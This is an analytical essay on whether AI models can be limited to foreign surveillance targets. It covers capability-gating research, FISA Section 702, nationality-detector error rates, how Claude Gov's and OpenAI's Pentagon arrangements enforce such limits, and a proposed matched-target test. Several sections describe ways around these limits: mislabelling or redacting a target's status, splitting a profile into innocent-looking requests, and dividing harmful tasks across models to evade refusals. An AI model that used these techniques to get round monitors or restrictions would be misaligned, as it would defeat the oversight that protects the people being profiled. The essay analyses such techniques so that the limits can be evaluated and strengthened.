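Here each b is a column of numbers, each a is a row, and g is the privilege level. A request at level 20 can use everything available at level 10 and more. Further training keeps the model usable at the lower levels. The operator can change the level for each request without retraining.

Vanagas, Mačijauskas and Lopata (2026), in *Capability-Gated Language Models*, gave each user a profile of levels instead of a single level. Their main model, a Qwen model with 1.7 billion weights, has 84 places where the operator can choose among ten levels. They searched for profiles that lowered its scores on hazardous biology, chemistry or hacking while leaving ordinary knowledge and fluency intact. They combined two restrictions by taking the lower of the two levels at each place.

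Restrictions combined fairly well. Adding another restriction to a profile that suppressed biology usually suppressed biology a little more. On questions held out of the search, the added restriction never raised biology performance by more than 2.4 percentage points, which was within the noise.

The model's usefulness did not hold up as well when restrictions were combined. A model gets a multiple-choice question right if the correct answer scores higher than its nearest rival. Suppose the correct answer leads by 3 points and each of two restrictions reduces that lead by 2. The model then answers correctly under either restriction alone but incorrectly under both. Vanagas and colleagues prove that two restrictions that seem harmless separately could, in principle, make the model get every question wrong when combined. The loss in their test was much smaller. Of 92 questions that the model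 answered correctly under the biology and chemistry profiles separately, it missed three when the profiles were combined. An operator with separate restrictions for several protected populations would therefore have to test the combinations it meant to use, as well as each restriction alone.

The restrictions were weak. Suppression fell by half or more on questions not used in the search. For hacking, the researchers found no profile that stayed within their limit of a 10 percent rise in perplexity, and the nearest one, at 12 percent, did not change hacking scores on the new questions. This may be because their method adjusts only some of the model's weights, or because hacking depends on too much of what the model needs for other work, as the Kimi results suggest. This kind of control also works only on users who can't alter the weights.

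### Which capabilities come apart

Most of this research concerns user scope and task scope. Keys, profiles and private experts determine who gets a capability, and the modules separate capabilities by subject. The experiments with Spanish come closest to separating them by population.

A Spanish module would contain much that English text doesn't need, including thousands of words and their grammar, which is probably why Spanish could be separated so cleanly. But the module's use would depend on the language and not on the speaker's nationality, as with the Sudanese phone calls in the earlier example.

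Roland and colleagues list as a limitation that clean separation may be impossible with any method when the capability to remove overlaps substantially with the ones to keep. They call such capabilities entangled. There was mild entanglement even in the Wikipedia experiment, where leaving out the biology articles made the weakly filtered model slightly worse at medicine, chemistry and the environment.

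Whether a capability looks entangled can depend on the test. GRAM separated cybersecurity well, but the data were research papers, and the test measured how well the model predicted their text. When Roland and colleagues looked at individual tokens, they found that switching off a module mostly hurt the prediction of a small number of specialised terms. A model can lose a field's vocabulary and still keep most of the skill. Moonshot's test required the model to break into software, which depends much more on general programming.

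Two populations who speak the same language are probably more entangled than any of the four subjects. A better comparison may be another GRAM experiment, which used children's stories on 48 topics. The researchers set aside four topics, including alien encounters and deadlines. All the stories were in similar English and served the same purpose, so they differed only in subject. A filtered model that had never seen a story about deadlines still predicted them as well as an ordinary model did 65 percent of the way through training. With GRAM, the figure was 61 percent. Models improve most early in training, so these gaps are small. If Americans' messages differ from foreigners' messages about as much as one story topic differs from another, a model trained without any American messages would read them nearly as well as a model trained with them.

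### What a foreign-only module would contain

Suppose a developer uses GRAM to build a model for foreign intelligence and trains a module on foreigners' messages. The core has already learned from general text how to read a message, follow a conversation and work out who knows whom. The module therefore mostly learns what the core lacks, such as dialect words, local names and how foreign institutions work. Switching the module off makes the model worse at analysing foreigners but no worse at analysing Americans, which is the opposite of what the developer promised.

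To protect Americans, the developer has to put what is specific to Americans into a module and withhold that module. The toy model from earlier shows how much this could achieve. It has a shared weight s, a weight a for population A (foreigners) and a weight b for population B (Americans), and the correct answer for both populations is 1. Here, b represents the American module. The table shows how the model performs on B after the developer removes b, depending on how the model learned.

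| How the model learns | s | a | b | Prediction for B without b | Squared error on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training on A and B | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0.11 |
| Examples of B change only b | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0.25 |
| No examples of B (data filtering) | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 0.25 |
| Examples of A change only a, and examples of B only b | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

An untrained model has an error of 1. After ordinary training, removing b leaves an error of 0.11, because the shared weight learned from both populations. Steering the examples of B into b raises that error to 0.25, the same as filtering. Neither method can raise it further, because the shared weight learns the rest from A. In a real model, the rest would be the general skill of analysing people's messages, which the model can learn from foreigners' messages.

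The American module would hold local knowledge, so a model without it might mistake Ithaca, New York, for the Greek island, or not know that the DMV is the office that issues driving licences. These mistakes would make its profiles of Americans worse, but a user could correct many of them with a page of notes in the prompt. It would also be hard to withhold the module from the permitted work, because foreign officials write about Washington and foreign students write home from Ithaca.

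The model fails completely on B only in the last row of the table, where the shared weight holds nothing. Each population then needs a module that contains the entire skill. Researchers have built roughly this kind of model, with separate modules and no core. Roland and colleagues left one such design, DEMix, out of their main experiments because it does badly when some subjects have little data. Each module has to learn basic language by itself from whatever data it gets. A module for foreign messages would need enough text to learn reading, reasoning and summarising from scratch.

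Even that design would not produce a foreign-only capability. In the toy model, the weight a has no effect on messages from B, but a real module processes whatever text the operator gives it. If someone switched on the foreign module and gave it an American's message, the toy model would predict s + a, which is 1 in every row of the table. The module would fail only to the extent that Americans' messages required something different, such as knowledge of their slang.

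The general skill can therefore be used on Americans wherever the developer puts it. It is available for every request if it is in the core, or whenever the foreign module is on if it is in that module. To prevent its use on Americans, the operator would have to switch the module off whenever the target was American, which would require identifying the target first.

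## Whether a model can tell who the target is

A model can treat foreigners and Americans differently only if its inputs differ between the two groups. US surveillance law is a good test case because it defines the protected group precisely and official reports describe how agencies try to apply the definition. The definition depends on citizenship, residence status and location, and an intercepted message may reveal none of these.

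### Who counts as American

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) sets out how US agencies can get court approval for foreign intelligence surveillance. It gives special protection to "US persons", which 50 U.S.C. § 1801(i) defines as citizens, lawful permanent residents (green-card holders), associations with a substantial number of such members, and companies incorporated in the US. Associations and companies that are foreign powers don't count. The definition doesn't mention language, ethnicity or birthplace.

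Section 702 of the act lets agencies collect foreigners' communications from US providers without a separate court order for each target. The *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026) from ODNI, the office that oversees the US intelligence agencies, lists three conditions. The target must not be a US person, the agency must reasonably believe that the target is outside the United States, and the purpose must be to acquire foreign intelligence. In testimony to the Senate Judiciary Committee, Brand (2016) calls the decision on the first two conditions a "foreignness" determination. The following examples show what an agency would decide about some imaginary people.

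| Person | US person? | Where they are | Possible Section 702 target? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A Sudanese official in Khartoum | No | Abroad | Yes, if likely to have foreign intelligence |
| The same official at a meeting in New York | No | In the US | No |
| A Sudanese student in Ohio | No | In the US | No |
| A green-card holder visiting an aunt in Khartoum | Yes | Abroad | No |
| A company incorporated in Delaware and run from Dubai | Yes | Abroad | No |

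If the official flies to New York, their voice, face and dialect stay the same, but they can no longer be a target once they land. If the student gets a green card, they become a US person but keep writing the same kind of messages. "Foreign" in this law is therefore a status that can change overnight, and a model trained on examples of foreign writing learns patterns in the writing instead of that status.

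FISA also allows an agency to target a US person if it gets an individual court order, for which it must show probable cause that the person is a foreign power or works for one. ODNI estimates that 49 of the 606 targets of such orders in 2025 were US persons. A model that couldn't analyse Americans would be useless in those 49 cases, so the agency would want a way to turn the limit off.

Congress postponed the repeal of Section 702 from April 30 to June 12, 2026 (U.S. Congress, 2026), and then let it take effect. But according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026), existing court authorisations stay in force until they expire, and the surveillance court reportedly issued a one-year authorisation in March. Sledge (2026), in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*, gives March 17, 2027 as the last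 day of collection. Baratta (2026), in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*, reports that supporters hope to renew the law through the annual defence bill. Negotiators had not settled the matter by November 18, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), a summary from early December.

If Congress does nothing, agencies will generally need an individual order for each target of this kind of surveillance. The definition of a US person would remain in effect, because it is in a different part of FISA.

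### How an agency decides that someone is foreign

Agencies collect under Section 702 by "selector", such as a phone number or an email address. Before they start, they must judge who uses each selector and where that user is, and record the facts behind the judgement. The Justice Department reviews each of the National Security Agency's decisions. ODNI estimates there were 349,823 targets in 2025, up from 291,824 the year before. It counts every selector as a separate target unless the agencies know that one target uses several.

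The agency judges whether an account's user is foreign before any model reads a message. The evidence for that judgement, which might be an informant's tip or a travel record, stays in the agency's files. If somebody then pastes the account's messages into a prompt, the model receives them without that evidence.

Official figures seem to show that US intelligence agencies almost never misidentify a target. *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2026), by the staff of PCLOB, a federal privacy watchdog, puts the NSA's compliance with its targeting rules at 99.82 percent or better from mid-2021 to late 2024. It concludes that agencies very rarely target US persons, even by mistake.

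However, the rate is based on the number of known incidents in a period, including late paperwork and delays in ending collection, divided by the average number of selectors in use. With 350,000 selectors, a rate of 99.82 percent would mean 630 incidents. Some of those would have nothing to do with nationality, and the count would miss any American whom everyone wrongly took for a foreigner. The rate therefore does not measure accuracy at judging nationality. That would require establishing the true status of a random sample of targets, and the report describes no such test.

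The board also had only one member when its staff issued the report, without a vote by a full board. Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026) quotes critics who say the report should not be taken seriously. This is a reason to be cautious about the report's conclusions, more than about the compliance rates, which come from assessments by ODNI and the Justice Department.

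### Americans in a foreigner's inbox

Even if every foreignness determination were correct, the data would still include Americans' communications. If a lawful target in Khartoum emails a cousin in Ohio who is a US citizen, the agency also collects the cousin's replies. PCLOB explains that this incidental collection happens when a target communicates with or about a US person, and that the agency gets only the exchanges with the target, not the rest of the American's correspondence.

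If the agency labels the whole inbox "foreign" and the model relies on that label, it will summarise the cousin's messages as readily as the target's. If it instead classifies each message by its author, it will skip the cousin's half of every conversation and probably misinterpret the other half. If it protects any citizen discussed in a message, it has to recognise that the "Sami" whose debts the target complains about is a citizen.

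The amount of such material may be growing. In 2025 the surveillance court approved collection aimed at the international drug trade. Goitein (2026), a critic of Section 702 from the Brennan Center for Justice, testified that the court expected this to bring in more communications of Americans. PCLOB similarly reports that the court thought the new category so broad that much of the information about US persons would probably fail the stricter test FISA applies to them, and that it made the NSA and CIA write that test into their procedures.

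Agencies can also search the data they have already collected for information about a particular American. The FBI made 7,413 such searches in 2025, up from 5,518 in 2024 but far below the 57,094 that PCLOB gives for 2023. The searches are lawful if they are reasonably likely to turn up foreign intelligence, and PCLOB credits them with helping to prevent attacks on people and infrastructure. Critics want the law to require a warrant. US law allows some analysis of Americans' messages but not all, so a model that either refused or allowed all of it would not match the law.

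PCLOB notes that the "US person" in many of these searches is a company or an association, and that the search term can even refer to a piece of infrastructure. A Delaware company's server logs would provide little useful evidence to a model trained to recognise individual Americans by how they write.

Sometimes the legal question depends entirely on motive. FISA forbids reverse targeting, which means targeting a foreigner as a pretext for surveilling someone in the United States. An analyst who is curious about a person in Ohio could name a relative in Khartoum as the target. The selector, the messages and the request for a summary could be the same whether the targeting was lawful or not, and then a model could not tell the two cases apart, however well it read the messages.

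### Guessing nationality from text

Language models are good at inferring personal details from what people write. In *Beyond Memorization* (2023), Staab, Vero and colleagues had models infer eight attributes, including location and place of birth, from the comments of 520 Reddit users. GPT-4's first guess was right about 85 percent of the time, and one of its first three guesses was right about 95 percent of the time. GPT-4 is now several generations old, and current models presumably do better.

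The test was easier than working with an agency's data would be. Staab and colleagues scored the models only on attributes that human readers had already inferred with some confidence, so the comments were bound to contain clues. Someone who complains about a particular tram line, for example, reveals roughly where they live, but many intercepted messages would contain no such clue.

Models can also recognise a writer's first language. In *Native Language Identification with Large Language Models* (2023), Zhang and Salle gave GPT-4 English essays by native speakers of 11 other languages. Without training for the task, it named the right language 91.7 percent of the time, compared with about 9 percent for guessing. A gate based on this ability couldn't establish nationality, because a native Arabic speaker may be a Sudanese official or a pharmacist in Dearborn who became a US citizen 20 years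 ago. The essay writers were also all learners of English, so the test didn't measure whether GPT-4 can tell native-born Americans from anyone else.

Neither study included citizenship or immigration status, the information the law requires. Inferring them from language or location can be very accurate overall but wrong for exactly the people the limit is supposed to protect. If a dialect has 40 million speakers, of whom 50,000 are US persons, a gate that treats every speaker as foreign is right about 99.9 percent of the time but wrong about all 50,000 US persons.

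Location has the same weakness in both directions. Treating everyone outside the US as foreign exposes Americans who live or travel abroad, and a phone number or internet address is only a rough guide to where somebody is. A phone with a Sudanese number can roam in Ohio, and a virtual private network can make a laptop in Ohio appear to be in Frankfurt. Accents in recordings and faces in photographs are evidence of upbringing and ancestry, and using them raises the problems described earlier for gates based on appearance.

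Longer inputs make the target easier to identify, since they may mention a passport renewal, jury duty or a vote in a primary, any of which is good evidence of US citizenship. But to find that evidence in a year of messages, a model has to read them all and draw conclusions about the writer's life. Identifying Americans this way therefore requires the same profiling that the limit may be meant to prevent.

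### Ten million records

Suppose a developer builds a good detector anyway. An agency has 10 million records, 2 percent of which are about domestic persons. The detector correctly classifies 95 percent of the records in each group and blocks those it classifies as domestic.

| | Let through | Blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 200,000 domestic records | 10,000 | 190,000 |
| 9,800,000 foreign records | 9,310,000 | 490,000 |

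The detector lets through 10,000 records it should have blocked, and blocks 490,000 the agency was entitled to use. Only 28 percent of the 680,000 blocked records are domestic, because foreign records are so common that 5 percent of them outnumber all the domestic ones.

Unless the detector improves, a developer can reduce one kind of error only by increasing the other. Suppose the detector scores each record, and the scores for domestic and foreign records follow bell curves of the same width. To cut the leak from 10,000 domestic records to 1,000, the developer would have to lower the blocking threshold so far that the detector also blocked about 2.3 million foreign records, nearly a quarter of the total. An agency that lost that much material would probably ask the developer to raise the threshold again.

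Sending the blocked records to a person for review would avoid losing them. But at one minute each, reviewing 680,000 records would take more than 11,000 hours, or five to six years of full-time work, and the reviewer would often have no better evidence than the detector used.

Counting records also understates how many people are exposed. If an American has 50 messages in the collection and the detector has an independent 5 percent chance of missing each one, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or 92 percent. In practice the errors would not be independent, because the detector would recognise some people nearly every time and others hardly ever, such as a citizen who writes in Sudanese Arabic about relatives in Khartoum. Fewer people would then be exposed, but far more of each person's messages would get through, possibly enough to build a profile of them.

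A developer could combine all of a person's messages before deciding whether they belong to the target population, which should improve accuracy for people who leave clues. The developer would need to know which messages came from the same person, and combining them won't help with people whose clues all suggest the wrong group.

### Targets that nobody mentions

The cases so far assume that the user is honest and the model only lacks information. But an analyst can also mislabel an American as foreign, by mistake or on purpose, or delete the line that mentions a US passport. A model that relies only on what the analyst tells it can't detect the mistake or the lie. If it answered only when it had proof that the target was foreign, it would refuse nearly every request.

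A user can also split up the work. To build a picture of someone's life from a pile of messages and location records, an analyst could make a series of separate requests:

1. Translate these messages into English.
2. List every name, phone number, date and place in them.
3. Merge the entries that seem to refer to the same person.
4. Work out the regular movements and contacts of person 4471.
5. Turn this table into a one-page summary.

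None of the requests mentions a nationality. The first two are routine office work, and by the fourth the target is identified only by a number. The file that links person 4471 to a name and a passport can stay in an ordinary database that the model never accesses.

A model could refuse the fourth request because of the task involved. But this would be a limit on the task itself, so the model would also refuse the work on foreign targets that the agency bought it for.

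The provider could instead monitor a user's requests together and notice that they add up to a profile. This is a better defence, but it still wouldn't reveal the target's nationality, and the user can send some of the requests elsewhere. In *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (2024), Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt divided harmful tasks, such as writing hacking scripts, between a capable model that refuses harmful requests and a weaker one that doesn't. The capable model did the difficult but innocent-looking parts, and the two models together succeeded much more often than either did alone. Splitting up a profile should be easier still, because almost all of its parts look innocent.

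### Records that the model lacks

A defender of foreign-only models can reply that the model doesn't have to guess who the target is, because the agency already holds a written foreignness determination for every selector it collects from under Section 702. Its software could attach that determination to each record and block any record without one. Ordinary users couldn't change the determination, much as a prompt couldn't change the authorisation signal in Huang and Singh's private experts. An official file on who uses an account is also much better evidence of who the target is than dialect.

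This is a good answer, and probably the only practical way to enforce a target limit, but the records have gaps. A determination about the target doesn't cover the cousin in Ohio, who may never have had one. It can also go out of date when the target moves or gets a green card. The government also buys personal data from commercial brokers, and that data doesn't come with a Section 702 determination.

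Finished intelligence reports are one place where the text does show a person's status. Agencies normally mask Americans' identities when they circulate these reports, replacing a name with a phrase such as "a US person", which a model could easily recognise. But someone must first identify the person as American, and the raw messages that analysts would most want a model to sort through have not been through this process.

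The company that makes the model also can't easily check whether a target is foreign. Those determinations are classified and belong to the customer, so the company can learn from a "foreign" label only that the customer's system attached it.

The reply also implies that the limit is outside the model. If the agency replaced the foreign-only model with an ordinary one but kept the software that withholds domestic records, Americans would be as well protected as before. If it instead kept the special model, trained to work only on records labelled "foreign", but let users write the labels themselves, Americans would lose that protection even though the model's weights were unchanged. The protection here comes from the database, the people who keep it accurate, and the software that users can't alter.

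A detector inside the model could still serve as a second check for domestic records that the database misses, but it becomes less useful as the database improves. Suppose the agency first uses its database to remove 99 percent of the 200,000 domestic records, leaving 2,000. The detector would catch 1,900 of these if its errors were independent of the agency's, and it would still block 490,000 foreign records. That is about 258 foreign records blocked for every domestic one caught, compared with fewer than three when the detector works alone. It would probably catch fewer than 1,900, because it is likely to misclassify the same Americans whom the agency has mistaken for foreigners.

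## What enforces the limits on government models today

A developer could put a limit on whom a model can be used against in the model's weights, its trained refusals, filters that check each request, rules about who gets access, or a contract. Anthropic and OpenAI have both agreed to terms with the Pentagon that forbid mass surveillance of Americans. Anthropic relied on the contract alone, while OpenAI also uses filters and staff to enforce its terms. Neither company has claimed in its published account that its model's skills work only on foreigners.

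### Claude Gov

Anthropic built Claude Gov using feedback from its government customers, and only people who work in classified environments can use it. Anthropic lists four improvements: the three described earlier (languages and dialects, intelligence documents, and fewer refusals of classified material) and better interpretation of cybersecurity data. All four could also help with work on Americans. A model that learns a dialect can understand anyone who speaks it, and training it to refuse less classified material can make it refuse less on other subjects. Server logs also look much the same in the United States as they do abroad.

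The restriction to foreign targets comes from the usage policy. The exception for foreign intelligence analysis leaves Anthropic's other bans in force, including those on domestic surveillance, weapons design and malicious cyber operations. Before it grants the exception, Anthropic considers:

- whether the model suits the proposed work;
- the agency's legal powers;
- the agency's willingness to keep talking to Anthropic;
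- the safeguards against misuse and mistakes;
- the independent and democratic oversight of the agency.

Most of Anthropic's list is about the customer. It includes whether the model is suitable for the permitted work, but not whether the model would fail at forbidden work.

The Pentagon's terms were looser than the published exceptions. By January 2026 they also allowed offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The terms had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

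The court also explained that Anthropic could do little to enforce those two prohibitions. The commercial version of Claude has three layers of protection: training that shapes the model's behaviour, software that detects harmful activity and sometimes intervenes, and the usage policy. In Claude Gov, the detection software only gives each prompt a risk score. It can't block anything, and Anthropic can't see the scores or the prompts. Anthropic also can't change a model or shut it down once the Pentagon has it. The court called the usage policy "a purely contractual limit."

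If an analyst pasted an American's private messages into Claude Gov and asked for a profile, the model might refuse because of its general training. If it complied, the software might record a high risk score, but Anthropic would probably learn of the breach only if someone in the government or at a contractor reported it.

The court took these technical facts from a declaration by Anthropic's head of public sector. Anthropic had a reason to stress its lack of control, since the Pentagon had accused it of having too much. But the Pentagon did not dispute the facts and relied on the same declaration for its argument about testing.

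Refusals have proved easy to adjust for a particular customer. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, although it presumably had the relevant knowledge. Anthropic then worked with its partners and the government so that the agency could use the model for its work.

### The dispute over "any lawful use"

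In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic began discussing putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the military's AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and allow all lawful uses. Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. On February 24, 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree, and it refused. President Trump then ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and in early March Hegseth formally designated the company a supply-chain risk.

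The Pentagon argued that a supplier shouldn't have a veto over lawful military operations. Emil Michael, who led its negotiations, said Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon it would have to call the company for permission for any exception to the bans. A commander would understandably object to making that call in the middle of an operation. Anthropic argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address.

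The surveillance dispute rests on the assumption that Claude can profile Americans. Anthropic even worried that the model might collect more information about US persons than the user intended. If Claude had been unable to profile Americans, Anthropic could have said so, and the two sides would have had much less to argue about.

The government issued the designation under two laws, and Anthropic challenged each version in a different court. On August 27 the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that one was unlawful and that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. On September 25 a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026).

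Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the appeals court's opinions. The judges held, two to one, that the law covers any company that might "manipulate" a product to deny its function, whatever the company's motives. Anthropic had said it has no remote "kill switch." The majority answered that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour by training each new version, and that the Pentagon can't keep using old versions forever. The dissenting judge thought the law was aimed at deliberate subversion and deception and did not cover a contractor that openly enforced its terms.

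On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The court had not decided by November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that it would probably grant the request. Meanwhile, the Pentagon has been replacing Claude. In September, Michael said that about 90 percent of the Pentagon's classified work had moved to other companies' models, as Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*.

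The appeals court's reasoning could discourage developers from training a target limit into a model. A limit the customer can't remove lets the maker deny the customer a function, and under this ruling the maker's good intentions would not matter. But the Pentagon doesn't reject all supplier controls, since it accepted several from OpenAI.

### OpenAI's filters and staff

OpenAI reached its agreement on February 27, the day the Pentagon broke with Anthropic. OpenAI provides its models only through the cloud, which keeps them off devices in the field. It runs programs called classifiers that check for forbidden uses, and it can update them as it sees fit. OpenAI engineers with security clearances help the government use the models, and cleared safety researchers are also involved. OpenAI says this arrangement lets it verify for itself that the Pentagon is following the terms, something Anthropic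 could not do with Claude Gov.

The contract's protection for Americans became stronger within days. The wording published on February 28 ruled out "unconstrained monitoring" of US persons' private information, which seems to allow constrained monitoring. On March 2, OpenAI added a ban on intentional domestic surveillance of US persons and nationals. The new wording also covers personal data bought from commercial brokers.

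The government could widen what counts as a lawful use by changing the law. OpenAI says the contract refers to surveillance and weapons laws as they exist today, so later changes would not loosen the terms. The published excerpts support this better for weapons than for surveillance. They cite the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons by its date, January 25, 2023, but cite the surveillance statutes only by name and original year, such as 1978 for FISA. Congress has amended FISA many times since then, and the excerpts don't specify which version applies, though the full contract may.

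The Pentagon could also break the terms. OpenAI says it could then terminate the contract, as with any customer. It would first have to discover the breach, which depends largely on the classifiers and the cleared staff.

In a leaked internal memo, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called OpenAI's safety layer "safety theater." The remark is weak evidence by itself, because Amodei runs a rival company and wrote the memo hours after losing the Pentagon's business. OpenAI argues that other AI companies have reduced their technical safeguards and rely mainly on usage policies, which is a fair description of Claude Gov.

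OpenAI has the stronger argument on enforcement. Unlike Claude Gov's monitor, a filter that the provider controls can stop an analyst who openly asks for a dossier on a US citizen. But the filter is much less useful against a request that identifies the target only by a number, like the earlier one about person 4471. A cleared OpenAI employee could ask who that person is, but the published terms don't specify whether the Pentagon would have to answer.

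The word "intentionally" also leaves a gap. An analyst who has the model summarise a lawful foreign target's inbox, including an American cousin's replies, has not set out to surveil an American, so the clause probably doesn't apply. It probably doesn't apply either if somebody has mistakenly labelled an American as a foreigner. The contract therefore restricts what the Pentagon tries to do, but an American's messages can still end up in the model. This may be a reasonable compromise, because US surveillance law also tolerates some incidental collection and an agency can't promise never to make a mistake.

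OpenAI is "confident" that the Pentagon cannot use its models for mass surveillance of Americans. It bases this confidence on its safety software, the contract, existing law and the involvement of its staff. It doesn't suggest that the models would be bad at such surveillance.

### Limits on volume

Some limits come from how an agency sets up its software. One US official told Vincent that GenAI.mil offered no way for other programs to call the models, and that users could not build AI agents on it or connect it to their inboxes. The official was complaining about lost productivity, but these restrictions also make mass surveillance harder, since a user who can easily paste in one person's messages by hand would struggle to do it for 100,000 people.

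This protects foreigners and Americans equally, so it isn't a limit on who can be targeted. It may also not last, because the official described a "vision" of adding these features. GenAI.mil is for unclassified work, so the complaint isn't evidence of how many records an analyst can process on the Pentagon's classified systems.

### One model, two products

AI companies also sell restricted models to ordinary customers. In November 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which use the same underlying model (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Fable is generally available and has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Organisations that work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos.

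The difference between the two products is therefore in their restrictions. Fable's safeguards limit which tasks the model will do, while the application process for Mythos limits who can use it. Both methods suit a company that keeps its weights private and wants to serve several kinds of customer from one expensive model. Moonshot publishes its weights, so it could not rely on such restrictions and cut Kimi K3.1 Pro's training data instead.

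Limiting a capability to certain targets is also an issue in hacking. When Anthropic announced an earlier Mythos model in April 2026, it offered the model for defensive cybersecurity and later gave government partners access. But a flaw in a widely used program is the same whether the program runs on an American hospital's computers or a foreign ministry's. Whether finding it is defensive or offensive depends on whether the user wants to repair it or break in. Anthropic deals with this by choosing who gets the model rather than trying to make one that finds flaws only in its owner's software.

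A company could sell a foreign-only model in the same way, as one capable model with a gate that checks the target. This would be harder than what Anthropic does with Mythos, because a provider can vet an organisation once, before granting access, while an intelligence agency constantly has new targets and keeps their identities secret.

The table shows what enforces the main limits in these arrangements.

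| Limit | Scope | What enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Gov is only for people in classified environments | User | Access rules |
| The Pentagon may not use Claude Gov for mass surveillance of Americans | Target | Contract |
| The Pentagon's intelligence agencies may not use OpenAI's models without a new agreement | User | Contract |
| The Pentagon may not intentionally use OpenAI's models for domestic surveillance | Target | Contract, OpenAI's classifiers and its cleared staff |
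| OpenAI's models may not direct autonomous weapons where a human must be in control | Task | Contract, cloud-only access, OpenAI's classifiers and its cleared staff |
| Fable 5.2 restricts dangerous work in cybersecurity and biology | Task | Safeguards on the model |
| Mythos 5.2 is only for approved organisations | User | Application process |

Training may reinforce some of these limits by making a model more likely to refuse, but none of them depends on the model being unable to do the work.

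### What a developer would have to measure

A developer would need different evidence to make the stronger claim that a model's skill works on foreigners but fails on Americans. One source could be a matched-target test, which gives the model pairs of tasks that differ only in the target.

Suppose testers invent 1,000 people and write a month of messages for each. They also write questions with known answers, such as who the person's closest friend is and whether the person is short of money. They then write a foreign and an American version of each case, in the same language and of the same length.

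The testers need two kinds of pairs. In the first, they change only a detail that reveals the person's status, for instance by replacing a Sudanese passport with a US one. If the model does worse on the American version, it has a gate that responds to that detail. In the second, they also change the names, places, slang and institutions, which tests whether the model lacks local knowledge. Human analysts should try a sample of the second kind first. If they also find the American versions harder, the model's lower score may reflect that difficulty rather than a limit.

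Testers run the test on the model before and after fine-tuning it on the mission data. They then try to raise its American score as far as they can within a stated elicitation budget. They do the same with a comparison model, a copy of the original that was never trained on the mission data.

These are four invented sets of results. The figures are percentages of correct answers, and guessing would score 25.

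| Result | Foreign cases, before → after fine-tuning | American cases, before → after fine-tuning | American cases after elicitation | Comparison model, American cases after elicitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The gain spreads | 60 → 80 | 65 → 82 | 84 | 72 |
| The gain stays with foreigners | 60 → 80 | 65 → 65 | 72 | 72 |
| A gate hides the skill | 60 → 80 | 65 → 25 | 83 | 72 |
| The limit holds | 60 → 80 | 65 → 25 | 30 | 72 |

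If the gain spreads to American cases, the transfer ratio is 17/20, or 0.85, and the mission training puts the fine-tuned model 12 points ahead of the comparison model on those cases. If the gain is limited to foreign cases, the ratio is zero and the lead disappears. The developer could then truthfully say that the mission training had improved only the foreign work. Calling the model foreign-only would be misleading, because it still gets 72 percent of the American answers right.

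When a gate hides the skill, the American score falls to the level of guessing and the ratio is −2. The ratio is also −2 when the limit holds, so testers can't tell the two cases apart from the scores before and after fine-tuning and need elicitation to do it. The comparison model's score of 72 percent shows that the testers' methods work on an ordinary model. Without it, a score of 30 might just mean that those methods were poor.

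The budget should be specific enough for someone else to repeat the work. It might allow two experienced testers 40 hours each to write prompts, plus 500 American examples for fine-tuning. The prompts should include the obvious tricks: calling the American a foreigner, deleting the passport, translating the messages and splitting the profile into small requests. The testers should try several kinds of fine-tuning, because a single method sometimes missed most of a hidden skill in the experiments on locked models.

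They should report the best result, since a user needs only one method that works. But if they try 50 methods on the same cases, the best score will be partly luck. They can avoid this by choosing the method on half of the cases and measuring its score on the other half.

The test also has to be large enough. If the model gets one version right and the other wrong in a fifth of the pairs, the difference between its foreign and American scores has a margin of error of about 9 points with 100 pairs and about 3 points with 1,000. A developer who tested 100 pairs and found "no significant difference" could have missed a fairly large one.

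Even if a limit held, it would hold only for the stated budget. A developer that never gives customers the weights could reasonably test only prompting and limit its claim to that kind of access. The comparison model also learned about Americans in pretraining, so it can't replace the rarer control described earlier, a model never trained on data about Americans.

Secrecy makes the test harder but not impossible. Even if the mission data is classified, testers can invent cases, and the scores needn't reveal how an agency works. The Pentagon and its cloud providers already test each new version of Claude before use. They give it prompts that imitate real work and compare its answers with those of other models and of people. They could add an American version of each case without changing much else.

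Neither Anthropic's announcement of Claude Gov nor OpenAI's account of its agreement includes a matched-target test. Anthropic gives no scores for any of Claude Gov's four improvements, so outsiders can't tell how much better it is even at the foreign work. Of the developers discussed here, Moonshot has published the closest thing to such a test, a comparison of Kimi K3.1 Pro with a version trained without the cuts. But that comparison measured the models' hacking ability without varying the target.
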